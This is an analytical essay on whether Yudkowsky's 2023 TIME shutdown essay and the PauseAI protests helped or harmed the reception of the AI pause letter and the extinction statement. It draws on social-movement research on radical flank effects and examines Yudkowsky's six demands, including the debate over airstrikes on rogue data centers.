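# Radical flank effects of Yudkowsky's shutdown call and the PauseAI protests of 2023

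## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the question asked about them

In the spring of 2023, two public statements drew the attention of newspapers and legislatures to specialists' worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control or even end human life. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, issued the first, known as the pause letter, in March. Its signers asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, issued the second on 30 May. Known as the extinction statement, it was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

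Others wanted much more, or pressed for it more loudly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had spent some twenty years on the dangers of superhuman AI, published an essay in TIME titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". In May, PauseAI, a new group from the Netherlands, began protesting outside AI companies. Sociologists use the term radical flank effect for how such people affect the standing of their milder allies. They can help or harm those allies, and people have argued for both in this case.

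### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released about two weeks before the letter made the news. The six-month pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, that would make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

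The signers also wrote that they wanted to pause only the race toward ever-larger models that nobody understands, not AI development in general. Two days after the press took up the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the call did not apply to systems already on the market. The signers cited the risks of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilization, but they did not use the word "extinction" in the letter.

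The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence that calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority on a level with two dangers that governments already take seriously. It contains no request to a laboratory and no proposal for a law. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that this omission let experts sign even if they disagreed about the exact dangers and the remedies, whereas a menu of thirty interventions "dilutes the message". The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* adds that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a public list of signers would let them see how many others shared that concern.

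The two texts accordingly drew different signers. News coverage of the pause letter led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but Roose noted that few people at the leading laboratories had signed it. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared briefly on the list before being removed, and that TIME could not confirm that every signature was genuine. The organizers of the extinction statement checked signers by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign,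 nor did Meta's other leaders.

Altman's case shows how much it mattered that the extinction statement did not call for a pause. He had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023), but two months later he signed the extinction statement, which had even less technical detail. A laboratory head could sign the statement and start training a larger model the next day without contradicting it, which was not possible with the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety made the same distinction in a later newsletter, saying that its statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risks, while the earlier letter called for a pause in training.

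Yudkowsky thought the pause letter was better than nothing but declined to sign it because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the group's *About Us*. For a protest at Microsoft's offices in Brussels that month, PauseAI (2023) asked governments to hold a summit on AI risks and to pause AI development until society was ready for it.

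### March to November 2023

- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute's date for the pause letter.
- 29 March: the press takes up the letter, and TIME publishes the shutdown essay.
- 31 March: four AI experts voice concern that the letter cites their work, as told in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter has more than 1,800 signatures.
- May: Hinton leaves Google so that he can speak freely about the dangers of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meet President Biden and Vice President Harris, and Altman then asks a Senate subcommittee for regulation.
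- 19 to 23 May: PauseAI protests at Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco and Microsoft in Brussels.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement with more than 350 signatures.
- June to August: further protests follow in New York, London, Melbourne and the Netherlands. For the one on 29 June, outside the British government's Office for AI, PauseAI (2023) quotes the extinction statement in its press release.
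- 22 September: six months have passed since the date on the pause letter, without the pause. The Future of Life Institute counts more than 30,000 signers.
- 21 October: PauseAI holds protests in several countries on one day.
- 1 November: the British government opens the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and PauseAI protests there. In its message to company leaders, PauseAI (2023) urges those who sign statements about AI killing everyone to say openly that they would rather not build it.

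Sources date the pause letter to either 22 or 29 March. The Institute's page and Reuters both give 22 March, and the Institute counted its six months from that day. Yudkowsky, writing on 29 March, described the letter as published "today", which is when most readers first saw it. Perrigo's report went online on 29 March at 04:01 UTC, one minute past midnight in New York, which strongly suggests that an embargo had just ended. Kahn (2023) followed in Fortune at half past six that morning and put the number of signers at more than 1,100.

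The letter and the essay reached the public within hours of each other, which makes the essay's effect hard to measure. The obvious method would be to compare how people received the letter before and after the essay appeared, but there was hardly any time between the two.

The extinction statement is unlikely to have been a reply to the PauseAI protesters, or a more respectable version of their warning, because it followed their first protests so closely. It came out exactly one week after the protest outside Microsoft in Brussels, which PauseAI's history describes as the group's first public action. PauseAI's own list of protests puts the London and San Francisco events a few days earlier, so the gap was eleven days at most. Roose reported that the statement's organizers first showed it to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, and that it then circulated through several laboratories,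 where employees added their names. Collecting 350 signatures that way takes time, so the text was probably in circulation before the Brussels protest.

The order of events limits what each radical act could have changed. The pause letter was finished before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, so the essay could affect only the letter's reception. The extinction statement came two months after the essay, so Yudkowsky might have influenced its wording and people's readiness to sign it, as well as the response. The protests could hardly have done more than affect how people received the statement after its release.

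### Radical flanks, contrast and assimilation

Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" to the study of social movements in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975), where she used it to describe revolutionary women's groups whose presence made other feminists look respectable. Herbert Haines later coined "radical flank effect". In a 1984 article on the funding of the American civil rights movement, he found that moderate Black organizations received more money as a radical Black movement emerged, though many would have expected donors to withdraw.

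A radical flank is the part of a movement that outsiders see as more extreme than the rest in its aims, its methods or both. The milder part is the moderate faction. The flank effect is positive if the radicals cause the moderates to gain support, funds or influence, and negative if they cause a loss. Gains the moderates would have made anyway, for example because the public had just discovered chatbots, are not a flank effect.

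Two opposite habits of judgment, contrast and assimilation, can produce these effects. Suppose a man gives loud parties. One neighbor asks him to turn the music down at eleven, and another angrily demands that the landlord evict him. Through contrast, the man may find the first neighbor reasonable compared with the second and turn the music down. He may instead group the two together, which is assimilation, and ignore them both as hysterical. The first neighbor's request is the same in either case. If the landlord and other tenants are listening too, they may not all react as he does.

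Whether the pause letter counts as moderate depends heavily on the comparison. It is mild next to Yudkowsky's essay but more demanding than the extinction statement, since it includes a deadline and a threat of government action. Without the essay and the protests, the letter would have been the best-known radical position of spring 2023.

### Securitizing moves

Both statements were warnings about survival. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of such warnings in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue, however dangerous, becomes a security issue only when someone presents it as a threat to the existence of something people value, such as a state, a nation or, in this case, the human species, and argues that the threat justifies emergency measures. These are steps outside the ordinary rules of politics,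 such as secrecy, conscription and limits on rights that a government would normally have to respect.

Such a claim is a securitizing move, an attempt that succeeds if an audience accepts it. The audience is whoever must be persuaded before the emergency measures can look legitimate. Depending on the measure, that may be voters, legislators, officials or other governments. Their response doesn't establish whether the danger is real, since an audience can reject a true warning or accept a false one.

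By this definition, the extinction statement is about half of a securitizing move. It presents a threat to survival, and its comparison with nuclear war hints at exceptional treatment, but the signers proposed no measures. The signers of the pause letter proposed only a modest measure, a six-month halt that laboratories might agree to among themselves, and never stated outright that humanity might die. Yudkowsky both stated the threat to survival outright and called for exceptional measures to prevent it.

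That is why assimilation could do more damage here than in a quarrel over music. If officials came to see the extinction statement as the first step in an argument for airstrikes, they might reject its claim about survival as well as think less of its signers. Contrast would have the opposite effect, letting officials accept the danger while feeling safely distant from Yudkowsky's remedy.

### The question

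Testing for a radical flank effect means comparing 2023 with an imagined version of the year in which Yudkowsky writes no essay for TIME and nobody protests for PauseAI. Everything else stays the same, including GPT-4, the two statements, Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute credited its letter with starting the worldwide conversation about AI risk. It cited a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. The Institute had an interest in crediting its own letter, and all of these developments also came after Yudkowsky's essay. Most of them might have happened without either the letter or the essay.

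The same list shows that "taken seriously" can refer to several measures. On the plainest one, whether laboratories paused, the letter failed, but it attracted a great deal of attention. Even a single audience can score differently on different measures, as when the heads of three leading laboratories endorsed the warning about extinction and kept building. A claim that Yudkowsky or PauseAI "helped" or "hurt" therefore means little unless it names the audience and the measure. The question is whether the two statements were taken more or less seriously than they would have been in a 2023 without the essay and the protests, by whom, and on what measure.

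## How radicals help or harm the moderates on their side

### The civil rights money

Haines based his finding about donations on the money that seven civil rights organizations received from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government from 1952 to 1970. He ranked the seven from the National Urban League, the mildest, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. Morgan (1990) reports in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book on the subject, that the moderates' income generally rose from 1957 on. SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, generally took in less after 1965.

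Haines interpreted the civil rights laws of those years the same way. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, but both met demands that the Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had been making for years. In Haines's view, officials who faced both these demands and more radical ones chose to meet the older, milder set.

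The income data is shaky. Morgan points out that 46 percent of it is estimated or missing. It also omits the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal supposedly made the NAACP look acceptable.

Even perfect accounts would not settle whether radicals helped moderates, because the causation could run the other way. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes how activists who see a moderate rival taking most of the attention and support may turn to disruption as a last resort. The moderates' success would then have produced the radicals, although the record would look just like a positive radical flank effect. Growing national anger about segregation could also have strengthened both wings of the civil rights movement.

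In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) also criticize the choice of cases. Most of the studies that found a positive effect looked at a single movement, often an American one, so their findings can't be generalized. They cite William Gamson's random sample of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945, in which having a more militant organization on the same side did not make the less militant ones more likely to succeed. They also object to Haines's use of money as a measure, because money is only a means and a movement can raise more of it while losing the argument.

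Their own study covers 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each of which aimed to topple a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Campaigns that ran alongside an armed struggle succeeded no more often than the rest. They also drew fewer participants, and campaigns with low participation were more likely to fail. The War Prevention Initiative, which summarizes peace research, reports that in the same study, armed groups that grew out of the campaign itself appeared to lower its chances of success. Chenoweth (2023), in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, reviewed the later research and came to a similar view of organized armed violence, but found the effects of unarmed violence, such as riots, more ambiguous.

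Guerrilla wars differ greatly from a magazine essay. These studies are also observational, and a campaign may attract gunmen because it is already failing. Chenoweth and Schock's distinction between three ways of being radical carries over best. A group can use more disruptive methods than its allies, demand a bigger change, or speak more violently and refuse to compromise. Historians have mostly studied groups that did several of these at once. Deana Rohlinger's work on the American anti-abortion movement, which Chenoweth and Schock also cite, is an exception. She found that moderate organizations could gain from their allies' extreme rhetoric but had to distance themselves once those allies turned to violence.

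Haines's encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicals by how little legitimacy outside audiences grant their aims, rhetoric and tactics. None of the three has a fixed scale, because those audiences change their minds. Much of white America, for example, once called the NAACP radical.

### Two groups on a page

To isolate cause, Simpson and colleagues invented the activist groups and randomly assigned which participants read about a radical one. The moderates' success therefore can't have produced the radicals.

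The 2,772 participants, recruited online in the United States, each read about two activist groups in turn. The first had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics, which made four versions. The second was moderate and was described the same way to everyone. Earlier researchers had nearly always found radical agendas and radical tactics in the same organization, so nobody had been able to tell which of the two helped or harmed the moderates.

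One experiment, with 1,116 participants, used descriptions of two animal rights groups. The first had either a mild agenda (better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating) or a radical one (an end to eating animals or using any animal product). Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or they blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. All participants then read about the second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations with singing and speeches.

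The other experiment, on climate, had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

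Average support for the moderate group came out as follows.

| What the first group was like | Animal rights experiment (out of 7) | Climate experiment (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

With both agendas combined, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment and from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment. Both gains are too large to attribute easily to chance, but they are small. Each is about 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Researchers call this figure d, and by convention they treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

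A radical agenda had much less influence. In the climate experiment, it did not significantly affect anything the researchers measured about the moderates. For support, the P value was 0.707, meaning that a difference at least as large would occur by chance about seven times in ten if the agenda had no effect. In the animal rights experiment, participants who had read about a radical agenda identified more with the moderates and differed in how much they thought other people supported the moderates, but they did not support the moderates significantly more themselves (P = 0.717).

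Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public gives more weight to what a group actually does, such as smashing a window, than to how it presents itself in a mission statement. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't make the agenda as radical as the tactics. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised participants' rating of how radical the first group's tactics were from 26 to 72 out of 100, while the radical agenda raised the rating of its agenda only from 40 to 66. A more shocking demand might have had a larger effect.

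Participants did notice the demands they read. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda reduced support for the radicals themselves by almost two points out of seven, about twice as much as radical tactics did. People strongly disliked the demand but gave the moderates little credit for not making it. This weakens the claim that Yudkowsky's essay helped the pause letter, if the essay's demand was what made it radical.

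Simpson and colleagues had every participant read about a moderate group paired with either a radical ally or a second moderate one. No participant read about the moderates alone, so the experiment didn't test how having a radical ally compares with having no ally. Nobody knows whether replacing Yudkowsky's essay and the PauseAI protests with another moderate letter in 2023 would have had much the same result as simply removing them.

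### From "less radical" to "more like me"

Simpson and colleagues propose a three-step explanation. First, participants who have just read about a group throwing stones and bottles find the next group's petitions tamer than they otherwise would. Second, most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they feel closer to a group that looks reasonable. Third, people tend to support groups they feel close to.

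The results of the climate experiment fit each step. When the first group was radical, participants rated the moderates' tactics as less radical (14.94 out of 100 instead of 19.14) and identified with the moderates more (59.02 instead of 53.78). They also said they were more willing to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event. The researchers estimated that between 0.6 and 1.9 points of the gain in support came through both steps in sequence, and further parts came through only one of them.

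Simpson and colleagues measured the intermediate steps but did not manipulate them, so some people may have decided to support a group first and only then come to identify with it. They think identification usually comes first, citing earlier research, but they concede that the influence runs both ways to some extent.

Participants also came to believe that other people supported the moderates, which seemed to increase their own support. When the researchers controlled for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative. They interpreted this as a partial tendency toward assimilation, in which some of the radicals' bad reputation transfers to the moderates. The benefits outweighed this harm in the experiment, but the reverse might be true with a different audience or pair of groups.

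Simpson and colleagues name two circumstances, neither of which they tested, in which radicals could harm the moderates on their side. The first is a delay between hearing about the two groups. Participants in the experiments read about both within minutes, which made them easy to compare. If weeks had passed, the radicals might have left only a general bad impression of the cause, which participants might then have applied to the moderates. The second is that opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one, whether or not that is true. Nobody in the experiments argued this, but the researchers expect it would reduce the moderates' gain and in extreme cases turn it into a loss.

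Someone who read the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay on the day both appeared was in roughly the same position as the participants. By the time the extinction statement came out, many of its readers might have remembered Yudkowsky only vaguely, as a man who wanted to bomb data centers.

### The same idea in other hands

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published theirs, so neither team copied the other. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups, one of which was radical only in its methods.

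The British experiment (N = 485) concerned two groups protesting a university's cuts to sustainable food at its events. One group demonstrated peacefully and wrote emails. The other either did much the same or harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when both groups were peaceful and 4.12 when the other was violent. This effect (d = 0.50) was more than three times as large as the one Simpson and colleagues had found.

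The American experiment (N = 455) concerned fracking, and its radicals rioted and vandalized the mayor's house. The moderates' gain in support was small (d = 0.16) and could easily have been due to chance. There was a clear effect on the violent group, which people supported less when they read about it alongside a peaceful group than when both groups were violent (d = 0.54). The moderates' gain was significant among participants who already sympathized with environmentalism but not among unsympathetic participants, though the difference between these two sets of participants was not significant.

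Dasch and colleagues offer one possible reason for the mismatch. The American article described the two groups as halves of a single organization that had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. Readers who know that the moderates and the vandals once belonged to the same organization may find it harder to judge them separately. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in country, issue and kind of violence.

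Neither experiment supports the first step in the explanation that Simpson and colleagues proposed, that radicals make moderates look less extreme. The American participants found the moderates about equally extreme beside either group, and the British participants rated them slightly more extreme beside a violent group, 2.32 against 2.08 (p = .041). So the moderates who gained the most in any of these experiments had come to look slightly more radical. Participants did identify with them more, which is consistent with that part of the explanation. Perhaps people were choosing between the two groups without changing their opinion of what either one did.

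Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found no significant effect. The moderates' gain was only d = 0.03 (p = 0.86), and identification with them did not change either. Kane had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.50. With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain of a little under 0.4, so it is evidence against the British figure but not against the 0.14 reported by Simpson and colleagues. Kane had calculated in an earlier draft that the experiment would have needed 615 people in each group to detect the American effect of 0.16. Kane adds that the sample was less conservative than the British one, had a smaller share of women, and included many people who seem to have skimmed the comprehension questions.

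*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger French experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were assigned to a comparison group. The more extreme the action, the more support the activists lost. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise. If French readers had reacted as American ones did, a sample that size should normally have revealed a gain like the one Simpson and colleagues reported.

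*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 adults in Austria, found that moderate climate activists gained from a radical flank if they openly distanced themselves from the radicals, but not if they endorsed them. Participants saw the moderates who kept their distance as less radical and identified with them more, as Simpson and colleagues had proposed. Chenoweth and Schock cite work by Holly McCammon and colleagues on the Texas women's movement, where moderates publicly disowned the radicals and found politicians more willing to deal with them. The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' study gained a little without commenting on the radicals, so disowning them may help without being strictly necessary.

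### A week on the motorway

All of these groups were invented. Social Change Lab, a research organization that studies protest, examined a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov question a nationally representative sample just before and just after the blockade, and 1,415 people answered both times. The moderates were Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity.

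Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. That alone is weak evidence, because the United Nations climate conference COP27 was in the news during the same fortnight and could have made people slightly more supportive of environmental causes in general. But people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew between the surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more.

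In a comment under the published summary, a reader who had worked on grant decisions doubted the second survey's finding that 92 percent of people had heard of Just Stop Oil. The reader argued that some respondents like to seem well informed and may also like to seem friendly toward environmental charities, in which case the survey would have measured a wish to look good. Social Change Lab agreed that the figure was inflated and disclosed that about 60 percent of respondents had claimed to know an organization that the researchers had made up.

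That number is startling, but it weakens the finding less than it might. Someone who always exaggerates does so in both surveys, so the exaggeration drops out when the researchers compare a person's answers before and after. The comparison does not rule out the influence of something else that changed during the fortnight. A person whom COP27 had prompted to follow climate news would have heard more about the blockade and might also have warmed to Friends of the Earth. The researchers reply that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with growing support for them. The relation was slightly negative, though not significantly so. This makes such explanations less likely but doesn't exclude them all. The researchers also acknowledge that their questionnaire put the two organizations side by side, which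 may have sharpened the contrast, as in the experiments.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not make people more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, donate to it or attend an event. There were also tentative signs of polarization. When people knew more about Just Stop Oil, those who felt little connection with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies less, while those who felt a strong connection tended to support them more. The study later appeared in *Nature Sustainability* as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Simpson also worked on the 2022 experiments, so the two strongest pieces of evidence for a positive effect are not wholly independent.

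### What extreme protest costs the cause

Radicals could help moderate organizations and still do more harm than good if they turn people against their shared goal. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and protest against Donald Trump. In all six, participants supported a movement less if its activists blocked highways, vandalized property or did something comparable. In five, they also supported the movement's central cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue.

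The explanation mirrors the one for moderates. People judged the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and withdrew support. The dilemma of the title is that the same actions can bring publicity and put pressure on institutions. An earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. In that version, activists were willing to use such tactics because they believed the tactics would win people over.

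Most of these participants read about one set of protesters and had no moderate group to prefer. Simpson and colleagues presented both a radical and a moderate group, which may be why participants who read about radical tactics were no less willing to eat less meat or back climate policies. In the French experiment, however, support was lower for measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The psychologist Nylund tested 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund reports that disruptive protest put people off the activists but that there was no evidence of harm to the wider movement or to climate action.

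Public dislike of radical activists is among the best-supported findings in this research, but whether they damage their cause is uncertain. This distinction matters for the AI warnings of 2023. A climate activist who blocks a road rarely changes anyone's mind about whether the climate is warming, because most people have heard about warming from many other sources. In early 2023 most people had heard very little about AI and extinction, so a bad first impression of the activists could have harmed their message more than it would in the climate case.

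### When each is likelier

Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of the field, summarized in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found that radicals sometimes helped moderates and sometimes harmed them, with few cases where they made no difference. Harm seemed more likely when radicals used violence. Moderates could gain even if the public disliked the radicals, as long as people could understand the radicals' concerns and did not think they had crossed a moral line.

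This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Simpson and of Dasch and their colleagues, in which moderates gained from allies who threw stones or injured a guard. The results probably differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. A participant who has just read about violence risks nothing by moving a slider toward the peaceful group. A campaign has to persuade people to protest in the street, where the violence might reach them, and to stay united while the police and the newspapers respond to both wings at once.

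Newspapers can help readers distinguish a movement's moderates from its radicals. In an analysis of German reporting described by the University of Hamburg, Meyer and colleagues found that journalists usually included the demands of the Fridays for Future school strikers in their coverage, but portrayed the road-blockers of the Last Generation mainly as extremists and criminals. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) links media framing and activists' tactics to how people judge climate activism, and links those judgments to support that requires some sacrifice.

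Nearly all of this evidence concerns the general public, and most of it concerns climate or animals. None of the experiments included ministers or legislative aides, who might know the moderates personally and easily tell them from the radicals, or might want a reason to dismiss both. The conditions below are therefore a guide to what to look for in 2023. Some are based on experiments and others on the researchers' expectations.

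| Condition | Favors contrast, so moderates gain | Favors assimilation, so moderates lose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the radicals radical | Disruptive tactics; a radical agenda alone had no reliable effect on support | Violence that crosses a moral line or keeps people from taking part | Experiments by Simpson and colleagues; the review that the University of Hamburg summarizes; campaign data from Chenoweth and Schock |
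| What moderates say about the radicals | They openly distance themselves | They endorse the radicals' actions, which at the least removes the gain | Experiment in *They're going too far* |
| What opponents do | They leave the difference visible | They persuade the public that the two groups are one | Expectation of Simpson and colleagues, untested |
| Timing | People meet both groups close together | People meet the moderates long after the radicals | Expectation of Simpson and colleagues, untested |
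| Ties between the groups | Separate origins | A shared organization or past | Suggestion by Dasch and colleagues from two experiments that differed in other ways |
| The audience's earlier views | Sympathy for the cause | Distance from the cause, where support for policies may also fall | American experiment by Dasch and colleagues; tentative signs in the Social Change Lab surveys |
| News coverage | Reports on demands and reasons | Reports on extremism and crime | German media analysis that the University of Hamburg describes; associations found by Testori |

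## What was radical in the shutdown essay and in the PauseAI protests

In the experiments with invented groups, disruptive methods helped moderates more than extreme demands did, so it matters which of the two Yudkowsky and PauseAI used in spring 2023. Yudkowsky made an extreme demand, but in a mainstream magazine. PauseAI's volunteers stood on a pavement in Brussels and asked for something close to what Elon Musk and thousands of others had requested two months earlier.

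### Why Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter

Yudkowsky opened his TIME essay by expressing respect for everyone who had signed the pause letter. He wrote that he would have backed a six-month moratorium if it had been part of any plan for human survival, but that he knew of no such plan.

The open letter's signers had written about "human-competitive" AI, but Yudkowsky expected the danger to come once a system was smarter than people, and he thought a laboratory might build one without noticing. He also thought six months was far too short. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first work on AI to GPT-4, and he guessed that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half that time. He expected the first serious failure to kill everyone, which would leave no chance to learn from it as engineers normally do.

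Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that asking for a small step first, as campaigners often do because they think they can get it, would mislead the public in this case. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, often replied that perhaps nobody should build such a system. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and he thought these people deserved to know how bad things were. He quoted an email from his partner about a child, Nina, losing her first tooth, and wrote that people who feared she would not live to grow up were past "playing political chess" over a six-month pause.

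### The six demands

Yudkowsky's first demand was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He considered exempting systems trained only for biology, without text from the internet, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated anything.

Yudkowsky then wanted to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which laboratories train their most powerful systems. The signers of the pause letter had not asked for this, since their pause would not have affected systems already on the market. Yudkowsky also never said how large a cluster or training run had to be to count as "large", while the signers had named GPT-4 as a threshold.

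His third demand was a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train a system. The ceiling would have to fall over the years because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If a new method needs only half as much, a fixed ceiling would permit a system that used to require twice the limit, so the ceiling would have to be halved just to keep the same systems illegal.

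Fourth, Yudkowsky said governments should immediately sign agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and should track every GPU sold. This was the least radical item, since the signers of the pause letter had also asked for large pools of computing power to be tracked.

The fifth demand made the essay notorious. If intelligence agencies learned that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted other governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

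Finally, Yudkowsky wanted governments to state openly that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He argued that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

The case for the last two demands depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. Yudkowsky wrote that under anything like current conditions, a superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. A person who believes that can reasonably prefer even a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. Someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred may well want more safety research and still find the airstrikes indefensible. The signers of the extinction statement agreed only that the risk deserved priority, so they could share Yudkowsky's view of the kind of danger while thinking it much less likely.

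In a note on 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

### Treaty enforcement or a call for violence

Readers soon argued over whether Yudkowsky had called for violence. His defenders replied that he had described how any serious treaty works. In their account, governments that ban a weapon try diplomacy first, then sanctions, then force as a last resort, and they announce the force in advance so that they won't need it. The defenders added that people who support a tax are not usually accused of promoting violence, although the police will eventually come for someone who refuses to pay.

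Yudkowsky argued along the same lines in a note of 30 March, which is included in later copies of the TIME essay. He said George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. He wrote that the distinction between lawful and unlawful force matters, even though lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force can sometimes be right. For example, he opposed many zoning rules but did not endorse shooting the city councilor who enforced them. In his view, critics were punishing him for stating openly what his treaty would require, when his openness should have made it easier for them to argue that it required too much.

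The critics had a better argument than the one Yudkowsky was answering. He had written about "a country outside the agreement", and unlike a government that breaks a treaty it signed, such a country never accepted the rules. One critic compared the threat to a robber's offer of "your money or your life". Another said that anyone who had urged the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which governments justified as preventing a greater danger, had plainly called for violence.

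On 31 March, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to threaten a country that had not signed. He defended the idea anyway, arguing that a plan that required every country to join voluntarily would be impossible.

In the same note, Yudkowsky rejected a circulating claim that the essay called for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He had meant that the alliance should bomb the data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also thought an alliance should state its terms well in advance, since unclear threats had helped start both world wars.

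Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, and others added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither attack led to a full-scale war, so a state can sometimes destroy a dangerous facility abroad without the disaster that the essay's critics feared. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen after a strike on a country that has them.

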